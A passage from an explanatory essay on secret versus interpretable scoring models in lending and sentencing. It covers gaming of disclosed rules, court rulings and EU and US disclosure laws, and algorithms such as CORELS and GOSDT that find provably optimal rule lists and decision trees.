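| Debts, which cause the whole gap | 90% | 720 of 800 | 90% |

If the test counts phone calls, the 300 make more calls but are just as likely to default as before, so the lender loses money. If it measures debts, and debts are the whole reason for the difference, the 300 become better borrowers by paying them off. The lender then makes more loans without its default rate rising.

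Rudin answers the argument that secrecy prevents gaming by saying that if people can game a system, it is most likely badly designed. She says that improving one's credit score "should actually correspond to an improvement in creditworthiness". She also cites work by Chang and colleagues on product ratings, which argues that if a rating measures quality accurately, publishing the method should lead manufacturers to make better products.

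Many real inputs belong in the middle row. High debts make repayment harder, but they may also be a sign of careless habits that remain after the debt has gone. An applicant can also borrow from a relative to pay off a bank, which lowers her recorded debt but not the total she owes. A designer could drop every input that is not a cause. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) points out that this can make people's efforts productive but can also make the model's predictions less accurate. Rudin's answer is therefore sound advice for designers, but following it may sometimes mean giving up useful information.

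An input can also be hard to game even if it does not cause the outcome. Defendants cannot change their age or their past offences, so publishing the three-rule list for predicting arrest gives them almost nothing to exploit. COMPAS, however, collects many answers that depend on the respondent's honesty, as Rudin and colleagues note. The risk of gaming in this case is a reason to ask different questions rather than keep the model secret.

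### Designing a rule that people will respond to

The theory of strategic classification treats the problem as a game in which the designer chooses a rule and people then adjust to it. An early paper by Hardt and colleagues (2016) examined how gaming can make a classifier less accurate. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) summarises their result: finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but there is an efficient method when the costs of changing behaviour take certain forms.

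The version that Björkegren and colleagues use is simple enough to work through. Suppose that a rule gives a person β units of reward for each unit of some behaviour. The person would naturally choose the level x₀, and moving to a different level x costs (c/2)(x − x₀)². The best choice is the one that maximises the reward minus the cost:

x = x₀ + β/c

People change a feature of their behaviour more when the model gives it more weight, and less when it is harder to change. If it is equally hard for everyone, everyone changes by the same amount, and the designer can cancel the effect by raising the pass mark. The damage comes when it is easier for some people than for others, because a high value might then belong to a good borrower or to someone who is good at gaming.

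A rule that ignores these responses can become very inaccurate. In a simulation designed to show a severe case, an ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 once people reacted. Refitting the rule to the new behaviour did not help for long, because people reacted again. After a thousand rounds, the rule was still alternating between two versions, with errors of about 8,400 and 1,100. A rule that allowed for people's reactions from the start had an error of about 7.

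The same theory shows when a firm could gain by publishing a rule based on a proxy. Björkegren and colleagues note that a change in behaviour can itself be informative if it is easier for the people the firm wants. In the loan example, 350 of the 500 applicants who fail the secret test would repay. Suppose the lender publishes a rule that requires a small weekly deposit for six months, and 300 of those 350 make the deposits, but only 20 of the 150 who would default do. The lender now makes 820 loans, and 750 borrowers (91%) repay. Even if the deposits don't cause anyone to repay, they separate reliable applicants from unreliable ones. This works only if applicants know about the rule.

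### A field experiment in Kenya

To find out how much harm disclosure does in practice, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya commonly decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid participants according to what it predicted about them. Typical weekly payments were similar to the loans these lenders offered at the time, about $4.80.

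The team first measured how hard each behaviour was to change, by offering randomly chosen rewards for specific actions such as sending a text or receiving a call. In its online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) estimates that the cost of manipulating outgoing calls is about fourteen times that of outgoing texts. By the formula above, the same reward per action would produce about fourteen times as many extra texts as extra calls. People also found it harder to change the variability of their call lengths than the average length.

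The researchers then fitted two kinds of rule to predict traits such as income and intelligence. One was a standard regression that keeps only a few inputs. The other, called strategy-robust, also accounted for how people would respond to the rule. In the versions printed in the appendix, the standard rule for income added 0.66 shillings for each outgoing call and deducted 0.50 for each text sent. The robust rule added 0.53 for each call but deducted only 0.10 for each text, because people could easily send fewer texts.

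In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some knew only what the app was designed to predict. Others also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see how their behaviour would affect their pay. The researchers rounded the numbers because people in focus groups had found decimals confusing.

Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the strategy-robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The July 2023 draft by Björkegren and colleagues reported losses of 17% and 6%, so the exact sizes depend on the analysis, but the robust rules lost much less in both versions.

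The experiment supports the defenders of secrecy on one point, since publishing an ordinary rule made its predictions clearly worse. But it was a hard test for disclosure, because the rule used pure proxies for income, such as making more calls, which does not raise anyone's income, and participants had nothing to gain from real improvement. The experiment therefore does not test Rudin's claim about a score built on causes. Even with proxies, careful design removed more than half of the loss from disclosure.

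The harm from disclosure also depended on what the rule predicted. In the researchers' model of behaviour, disclosing the standard income rule would raise its typical error from $3.57 to $3.88, while the robust rule's error would stay at about $3.59. For intelligence, the standard rule's error would barely rise, from $4.97 to $4.99. These figures are modelled, not measured, but they suggest that a firm should estimate the effect for its own rule before claiming that disclosure would be ruinous.

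Real borrowers might game the rules more effectively than the participants did, because each challenge lasted less than a week, while borrowers could practise for months and share advice. But a lender can use records that are harder to alter than a count of texts. The robust rules were also short enough to fit on a phone screen, so in this case a rule did not have to be unreadable to resist gaming.

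### Where secrecy still helps

Secrecy does not end gaming either. Companies spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their websites to rise in search results, although search engines do not publish their full formulas. Björkegren and colleagues also recount a news report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out the lender's secret rule, in effect a model extraction, then used it to take $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

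Hidden rules may also favour some applicants over others. People who can afford advice, or who can apply many times, learn what works while the rest have to guess. Publishing the rule removes that advantage, but people still differ in their ability to act on it. In the Kenyan experiment, participants who described themselves as good with technology found it easier to change what the app recorded.

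The case for secrecy is much stronger in fraud detection, spam filtering and malware detection. Rudin's argument about real improvement does not apply there, because a fraudster who learns the rule will not become honest to satisfy it. Tramèr and colleagues call confidentiality critical to the usefulness of such models, because an adversary who learns the model can often avoid detection. Their own attacks show that secrecy may not last if the adversary can submit unlimited test cases. But even temporary secrecy is valuable, since the owner can change the model before the adversary works it out.

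Lenders need both a scorecard to decide whether a truthful applicant gets a loan and models to check whether the application is true. A bank could publish the scorecard and keep the checks secret.

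## Laws that limit secrecy or require disclosure

A bank that could safely publish its scorecard may still prefer to keep it secret. Rudin thought only a policy change would overcome this preference, and she proposed two rules.

### A ban and a reporting duty

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. She suggests treating the sale of a black box in that situation as a kind of false advertising. Developers would have to look for an interpretable model before selling an opaque one.

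Her weaker proposal would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task. Buyers could then decide whether any extra accuracy justified the opacity. The organisation would at least have to try interpretable methods, and if it made little effort, an outsider might embarrass it by building a more accurate interpretable model.

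Rudin expects the ban to end the sale of recidivism scores and possibly of credit scores. She proposes replacing the lost licence fees with a lump-sum payment for a public model. She thinks the public benefit would attract academics and charitable foundations, as it did with the PSA. But a single payment would leave the developer with no income for later checks on the model.

Rudin leaves most of the practical details open. Producing an interpretable model proves that one exists, but a failed search does not prove that there is none. The seller has the data to search properly but would lose its product if it found such a model, and academics who would be glad to find one often lack the data. Angelino and colleagues could challenge COMPAS because the Broward County records were public, whereas credit files are private. A regulator could let outside teams train models on the seller's data under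 a confidentiality agreement, then test every model on cases that none of the teams had seen. This would be slow, and more people would see the borrowers' records.

The regulator would also have to decide what counts as equal accuracy. If two models disagree about 10% of people and the regulator tests both on the same n cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.10/n). With 1,000 cases that is one percentage point, so the test could not reliably distinguish a tie from a gap of nearly two points. Measuring the gap to within half a point would take about 16,000 cases, and a small county might need many years to collect them.

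Even when the loss in accuracy is measured precisely, deciding whether it is acceptable is a value judgment. At a bank with 100,000 applicants a year, a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong predictions. The bank might consider that a serious loss, while a regulator might accept it in return for decisions that applicants can check. The law would also need to define "interpretable", and Rudin's definition is so broad that a court would find it hard to decide whether a particular model qualifies.

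Rudin warns that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work. This is plausible, because the ban would create a risk no developer could control. A company might spend six years on a black box, then have to withdraw it because a university published an equally accurate scorecard. The reporting duty would not create this risk, since the black box would remain legal, but it would put less pressure on a seller whose customers do not care about opacity.

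### A Wisconsin defendant and a secret score

Courts have had to decide what a person can demand under existing law. In February 2013, police in Wisconsin found Eric Loomis driving a car that someone had used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to eluding an officer. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge considered the score and sentenced him to six years. Loomis appealed, arguing that the secret formula violated his constitutional right to a fair procedure, known as due process, because he could not challenge the formula's scientific validity. He also objected that COMPAS used his sex in calculating the score.

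In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could see his scores and check the answers behind them, though not how the company weighted those answers. The court allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It also required any report containing a score to carry written warnings, including one that the company had kept its method secret. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

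The right to check one's answers has some value, but it was not enough for Glenn Rodríguez, who could see that an answer on his form was wrong but not how much it affected his score. The warnings have a similar weakness. A judge can learn from them that the weights are secret, but not how to allow for what the score leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. If the formula were published, they could see the omission.

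### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

European law requires more disclosure. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in the Court of Justice of the European Union, involved a woman identified as CK. A phone company had refused her a mobile contract at €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also showed her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

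An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The firm added nothing, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had complied. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by the second court said the firm should disclose the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the firm should also list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The second court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the law required.

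The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, clearly enough that she can understand which data it used and contest the result. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the calculation is complex. The Court also held that handing over a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because CK could not be expected to follow either. It suggested that the firm might satisfy the law by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and has the drawbacks and the risk of leaking the model already described.

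The judgment therefore does not require an interpretable model. It does help to settle whether European law requires an explanation to be faithful to the model, which Rudin described as unclear in 2019. An explanation of what the firm "actually applied" can hardly come from a second model that produces similar scores from different variables. A firm with a short scorecard could easily meet the duty by using the scorecard as the explanation, but a firm with a neural network has to produce a faithful explanation some other way.

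EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible in the trade, is valuable because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. The Court also ruled that a firm that believes an explanation would reveal such a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the person's and can order full, partial or no disclosure. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance like this.

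The main advance over *Loomis* is that an independent body can examine the hidden information even when the seller claims it is secret. For an individual, however, this remedy can be slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the judgment in Luxembourg, which left the Viennese court to decide what information CK should receive.

### What the law requires in late 2026

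The main laws on automated credit decisions in the EU and the United States require explanations or reasons, but none requires an interpretable model. A company can try to produce the explanations or reasons from a black box.

| Law | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation of a fully automated decision, and usually a chance to contest it before a human | In force |
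| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Information that lets the buyer of a high-risk system interpret its output | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system, even if a human made it | General start date has passed, but practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | In force, but the regulator has withdrawn its guidance on complex models |

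Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A company can still automate the decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice largely stopped credit bureaus from using the word "solely" to avoid these rules on the grounds that a lender makes the final decision. It held, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA, that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. These provisions could still change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider package. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that lawmakers expect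 to agree on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires sellers to make such systems transparent enough for the buyer to interpret and use their output properly. This comes closest to a requirement about the model itself, but a seller could argue that a black box with good instructions and a post-hoc explanation satisfies it.

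Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending law, postponed it and the other main requirements for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

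Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system must provide the explanation, and it relies on the seller for the necessary information. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part. A lender whose loan officer merely considered a score could therefore owe an explanation under Article 86, even if Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply.

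The amending law did not change the date on which Article 86 starts to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face a dispute over whether it covered any systems yet.

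If a seller puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only once the design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged black box for years, although the GDPR would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

Some of the Act's transparency rules did start in August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) lists duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes. These duties do not require an explanation of how the system reached a decision.

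In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice with specific reasons. The woman refused by the loan scorecard might receive a notice that lists her missed payment and her short time in her job. The notice would not have to include the points, so she might not learn that she would have got the loan if only one of the two had counted against her.

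The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has explained how this duty applies to complex models. According to National Law Review, the CFPB's 2022 circular said that a lender cannot excuse itself because its technology is too complicated, opaque or new. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not tick reasons on the regulator's sample form unless those reasons accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

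The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents that the bureau said it should not enforce or rely on during a review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. Applicants no longer have the regulator's written statement that complexity is no defence, but a court could reach the same conclusion from the Act itself. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advises companies that state and federal enforcement and private lawsuits will continue to shape their legal obligations.

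### A credit bureau that published its criteria

SCHUFA has gone further than these laws require. In March 2026 it introduced a new score that it calls completely transparent. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* reports that the old method used 250 criteria. The new one uses twelve. It gives people points for each, according to Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance publication. PwC Legal says consumers should in principle be able to reproduce their own scores.

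The SCHUFA case tests the claim that a credit bureau must keep its method secret. SCHUFA collects data from more than 10,000 companies, so a rival that knows the twelve criteria still lacks the information needed to score most people. The data protects SCHUFA's business in a way that a secret formula would not. A smaller company that bought its data from someone else would have less protection.

SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* says that only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores had adopted the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to use it by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they can switch. Until a lender switches, a consumer may be able to reproduce the new score but not the one that lender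 uses.

Some people are dissatisfied even with a readable score. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints from people whose rating fell from very good or excellent to good, acceptable or sufficient, although their finances had not changed. One person called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints do not show how common this reaction is, and they stem partly from the change of method itself. But they suggest that publishing the criteria is not enough if nobody explains why a person's rating has changed.

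### An economic case against mandatory simplicity

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that requiring fully transparent models can leave both lenders and regulators worse off. They imagine a lender that builds a model and a regulator that wants something slightly different, such as fewer loans that would fail in a recession. The regulator cannot understand the whole model and sees only a summary, made by running a simple regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables.

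The regulator can force the lender to use a simple formula containing only those variables, which gives the regulator full control. Alternatively, it can allow any model whose summary shows the weights it has prescribed. The lender will then obey on the summarised variables and please itself about everything else:

lender's model = regulator's weights on the summarised variables + lender's preferred remainder

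Let r_R be the part of the regulator's ideal model that the summary leaves out, and r_L the same part of the lender's. If both care about the same group of borrowers, the regulator's loss under each policy is:

simple formula: average of r_R²

complex model with a summary: average of (r_R − r_L)²

The complex model includes the lender's version of the remainder, which the simple formula omits. The simple formula is therefore better for the regulator only if the lender's version is worse than none.

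Blattner and colleagues give the example of a home-equity credit line, a loan secured on a house. In good times, having one may suggest that a borrower will repay, but in a recession it may suggest the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender wants to add 5 points to such a borrower's predicted chance of repayment and the regulator wants to subtract 10. They agree on the effect of past defaults. If the summary covers only past defaults, the lender adds its 5 points unnoticed and misses the regulator's target by 15. A simple formula based only on past defaults leaves out the credit line and misses the target by 10, so it is better.

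If the summary covers the credit line instead, the regulator can insist on subtracting 10, and the lender has no reason to distort the effect of past defaults. The complex model then does exactly what the regulator wants, whereas a simple formula based on the credit line would lose the information in past defaults. Blattner and colleagues conclude that regulators should summarise the part of a model on which they expect to disagree with its owner. Most explanation tools instead pick the variables that best describe the model's predictions on average.

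They tested the idea on credit bureau data. Their lender trained boosted trees, a model that adds together many small decision trees, on more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 variables. Without oversight, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. A summary of the variables that mattered most on average reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a summary focused on differences between the groups reduced it almost to zero. A simple regression on a few variables predicted considerably worse and reduced the gap by only 1.0 point.

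Less accurate predictions can hurt some borrowers as well as lenders. Suppose half of a lender's customers have a 2% chance of default and the other half a 10% chance. A lender that can tell the two groups apart can charge each for its own risk. If a simple model cannot tell them apart, the lender has to charge everyone for the average risk of 6%. The safer half then pay more, and some of them may decide not to borrow, while the riskier half pay less.

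The conclusions depend on the assumptions. In the version that Blattner and colleagues solve in detail, the lender and the regulator both measure their losses by squared error, the summary is a linear regression, and the regulator knows the statistical patterns in the data as well as the lender does. Real regulators usually know much less. They must also know in advance where a model is likely to go wrong, because a summary aimed at racial differences may not reveal a clerk's data-entry error or an unsuspected fault in the training data.

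The model also measures only how well the predictions serve the regulator's aims. In the model, the audit is private and an applicant gains nothing from being able to follow the decision. Rudin's case for interpretability rests partly on applicants benefiting in this way, and a regulator that valued that benefit might accept some loss of accuracy.

The experiment is also a weak test of interpretable models in general. Its transparent model was a linear regression on a few variables. Other interpretable models can fit a separate curve for each variable while still showing what each one contributes. Rudin's ban would not have applied to that lender on this evidence, because the simple model was clearly less accurate. The paper argues against requiring simplicity everywhere, which Rudin also opposes. Her reporting duty would help to settle the remaining disagreement, because each lender would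 have to show how well a carefully built interpretable model performed on the lender's own data.

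## Finding the best small rule list or decision tree

Under Rudin's proposed duty, a lender's reported results would depend on how well it had searched for interpretable models. If a search produces only poor models, there may be no good ones, or the algorithm may have missed them. Rudin notes that with most algorithms, an analyst cannot easily tell which is true. For rule lists and decision trees, researchers have built algorithms that can remove this doubt on many datasets by finding the best model of a given form and proving that no other is better.

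### The objective and the number of candidates

Rudin defines the best model as the one with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

The size is the number of rules in a list or the number of leaves in a tree. A leaf is an end point, where the tree makes its prediction. The constant λ plays the same part as C in the general objective described earlier. With λ at 0.01, each rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. For example, a five-rule list that misclassifies 30% of the training cases has an objective value of 0.35. A three-rule list that misclassifies 31.5% is better, with a value of 0.345, because the two extra rules reduce the error by only 1.5 points.

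An algorithm could in principle try every rule list. Suppose it has 100 candidate conditions, such as "debts exceed 40% of yearly income". Each rule predicts the more common outcome among the training cases it decides, so the algorithm only has to choose the conditions and their order. The order matters because the first matching rule decides each case. There are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ordered lists of three conditions, about 9 billion of five, and about 7.5 × 10^15 of eight. A computer that checked a million lists a second would need about one second for the three-rule lists, two and a half hours for the five-rule lists, and 240 years for the eight-rule lists.

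The penalty limits how long the best list can be. A list with no rules, which predicts the more common outcome for everyone, is wrong at most half the time and has no penalty, so its error plus penalty is at most 0.5. With λ at 0.01, the penalty alone exceeds 0.5 for any list of more than 50 rules. Angelino and colleagues prove this limit in general form. It still leaves about 3 × 10^93 possible lists.

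### What NP-completeness says about real data

In 1976 Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, so there is probably no fast algorithm that finds the best tree for every dataset.

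The theorem is about the hardest cases as problems grow without limit. It does not say that any particular dataset is hard, and people who want a readable tree are not asking for one of unlimited size. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions it asks before making a prediction. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, count the groups of cases that a tree of limited depth could produce. Each group corresponds to a set of conditions with a yes or no answer to each. With q conditions and a maximum depth of D, the number of groups is at most

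C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) × 2 + C(q, 2) × 2² + … + C(q, D) × 2^D

where C(q, k) is the number of ways to choose k conditions from q. For 100 conditions, that is 1.3 million groups at depth 3 and 2.5 billion at depth 5. A modern computer can handle 1.3 million groups easily. Extra rows of data matter much less than extra depth, because for a given set of conditions the worst-case running time grows only in proportion to the number of rows.

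Rudin makes a similar point about interpretability constraints in general. She says that problems that are hard in theory may still be solvable, although real cases are often difficult too.

### Where greedy methods go wrong

For decades most software avoided the full search. CART, a method published in 1984, builds a tree greedily. It chooses the split that helps most at that moment, repeats this within each of the two resulting groups, and never reconsiders an earlier split. Once the tree is large, CART prunes branches that contribute little. This is very fast, but CART does not optimise any overall objective, as Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

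An invented example shows how a greedy method can fail. A bank lends to seasonal workers, half at ski resorts and half at beach resorts. Half of each group must repay in winter and half in summer. Borrowers repay if the loan is due in the season when they earn, and default otherwise.

| Tree | Leaves | Training error | Objective with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 1 | 50% | 0.51 |
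| Split by job | 2 | 50% | 0.52 |
| Split by job, then by season for ski workers only | 3 | 25% | 0.28 |
| Split by job, then by season for everyone | 4 | 0% | 0.04 |

Neither job nor season alone predicts default, a pattern called exclusive-or. A learner that accepts a split only if it brings an immediate gain stops at 0.51 and never reaches the tree that scores 0.04. CART can keep splitting without such a gain and prune later, so it might find the right tree in this tidy case. But real records also contain irrelevant columns. In any finite sample, some of them will appear slightly related to default by chance, and CART will split on those first.

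Greedy methods also lose accuracy on less extreme patterns. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) generated data from random trees of depth 3, so they knew the true tree. With a depth limit of 3, CART's accuracy levelled off at about 98% as the data grew. It did not recover the true tree even with a limit of 4. Without a limit it reached 100%, but used 11 leaves where the true tree had 8. When the researchers added more variables, CART made more unnecessary splits and its accuracy fell, while the optimal method's accuracy stayed the same.

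Another weakness is that a greedy method cannot usefully aim at the error rate itself. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers defaulted, and a split puts all 20 in one group of 50. The tree still predicts repayment in both groups, so it still makes 20 mistakes, and a learner that counted mistakes would see no benefit in a very informative split. CART therefore uses a substitute such as Gini impurity, which for a group of n cases with a share p of defaults is

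n × (1 − p² − (1 − p)²)

The split lowers this from 32 to 24, so CART makes it. An optimal method looks at the whole tree, so it does not need the substitute. On 109 real datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees predicted new cases significantly better when the algorithm minimised mistakes rather than Gini impurity, while the opposite was true for greedy trees.

### How CORELS avoids most of the search

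CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three-rule list for predicting arrest, uses a method called branch and bound. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best score that any list with the same beginning could have. If that score is not good enough, it discards every list with that beginning.

Suppose the first three rules of a list have misclassified 10% of all training cases. Later rules cannot correct those mistakes, because the first matching rule decides. Any list that begins this way therefore has a loss of at least 0.10 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.13. If CORELS has already found a complete list with a loss of 0.12, it can discard every list that begins with those three rules. With 100 candidate conditions, that removes 7.7 billion eight-rule lists in one step.

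Angelino and colleagues add several other shortcuts. If the first three rules have misclassified 8.5% of the cases, the minimum cost is 0.115, which is below 0.12. But a fourth rule would raise the minimum to 0.125, so CORELS needs to check only the list that stops after three rules. It can also ignore rules that decide very few cases. Deleting a rule that decides 0.5% of the cases adds at most 0.005 to the error and lowers the penalty by 0.01, so that rule cannot belong to the best list.

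Some mistakes are unavoidable. If ten people have identical records and three of them were arrested again, any rule list will misclassify at least three of the ten. CORELS includes these mistakes in its minimum from the start, which lets it discard more lists.

CORELS also shortens the search by comparing lists that begin with the same conditions in different orders. Three conditions can begin a list in six orders. All six apply to the same people and leave the rest for later rules, so CORELS keeps only the order with the fewest mistakes. For five conditions, it keeps one order out of 120. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this step.

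Efficient programming makes each check fast. For every condition, CORELS stores a string with one bit per person, set to 1 if the condition is true of that person. To find the people a new rule would decide, it combines the string for that rule's condition with the string for the people no earlier rule has matched. A processor can do this for dozens of people in a single operation. CORELS also stores the minimum penalty for each list it may still extend, so when it adds a rule, it only has to add λ and the new rule's mistakes to that figure.

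According to Rudin, CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. On Angelino and colleagues' datasets, which had thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds but took up to about ten minutes to prove it was the best. An analyst who doesn't need the proof can often stop much earlier, but she can't be sure that no better list exists.

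CORELS can prove that no rule list built from the given conditions has a better objective value on the training data than the one it found, which an ordinary failed search cannot show. This proof could help a regulator enforce Rudin's ban on unnecessary black boxes. But it does not cover other kinds of interpretable model, and a seller could make rule lists look worse by leaving out a useful condition.

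### From rule lists to decision trees

There are many more trees than lists. Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua (2025), in *RS-ORT*, calculate that for a dataset on concrete with 1,030 rows and 8 numeric variables, a tree with only three splits could combine variables and cut-offs in at most 139 billion ways.

Once a tree has split the cases into two groups, the best subtree for one group does not depend on the other, so an algorithm can solve each group separately. It can also save each answer and reuse it, a method called dynamic programming. For example, borrowers who missed a payment and have high debts form the same group whichever condition the tree tests first, so the algorithm needs to find the best subtree for them only once.

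In 2020 Jimmy Lin, Rudin and others published GOSDT, which combines dynamic programming with strong rules for discarding parts of the search. It also merges people with identical records and stores only the number with each outcome. In 2022 Hayden McTavish, Rudin and others shortened the search by first training a black-box reference model, such as an ensemble of many trees. They used it to choose cut-offs, estimate how large the final tree should be, or guess how low its error could go. This can save a lot of time, but if the reference model misses an important cut-off, the search will miss it too.

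SPLIT, which Varun Babbar and colleagues published in 2025, gives up part of the guarantee in a different way, by searching the top of the tree exactly and building the lower levels greedily. The lower levels are a sensible place to save computation, because a bad split there affects far fewer cases than one at the top.

*Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (Hu, Chen and Allen, 2026) presents a method that can start from a CART tree and repeatedly replace part of it with something better. An analyst who runs out of time therefore still has a usable tree. In tests on 27 public datasets, the method sometimes proved a tree optimal faster than general-purpose optimisation software that also started from a good tree. To save time, it considers only some of the possible cut-offs, so its proofs apply only to those cut-offs. The researchers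 show that this restriction can exclude the true best tree.

Most of these solvers need yes-or-no conditions, so somebody must first choose cut-offs for numbers such as income. RS-ORT avoids this step for regression trees, which predict a number instead of a category. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues report that it handled datasets with up to 2 million rows in four hours, with a guarantee on how well the tree fits the training data.

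### Run times and time-outs in 2026

The most useful recent comparison is in Tu and Fan's *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026). They ran several solvers on 11 public datasets with 1,372 to 786,363 rows and 27 to 315 yes-or-no conditions. Each solver had ten minutes per problem. The table shows the number of datasets on which each solver proved that it had found the best tree, with λ at 0.01.

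| Solver | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOSDT | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| MurTree | 11 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| STreeD | 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Tu and Fan's column-generation solver | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

MurTree (2022) and STreeD (2023) are dynamic-programming solvers. STreeD took an average of 3 seconds at depth 3, 87 seconds at depth 4 and 283 seconds at depth 5, counting runs that reached the time limit. Tu and Fan's solver took 0.3, 10 and 88 seconds at the same depths. It divides the tree into overlapping pieces, finds good choices for each piece, and requires the choices to match where neighbouring pieces overlap.

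Some of this advantage probably comes from hardware. Tu and Fan's solver used a graphics card for most of the problems at depths 4 and 5. In the main comparison at these depths, a related solver of theirs, which could also use the graphics card, proved 41 of 44 trees optimal, while STreeD proved 33. In a separate experiment, the related solver ran on eight processor workers alone and proved 29 of 44 optimal within ten minutes. An analyst without a suitable graphics card may therefore see much less improvement.

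Even the fastest solver failed on three of the 88 problems in the full benchmark, which also included runs with no penalty for size. All three were at depth 5. Two used 315 conditions and 101,766 records of hospital stays by people with diabetes, and the third used 786,363 card transactions.

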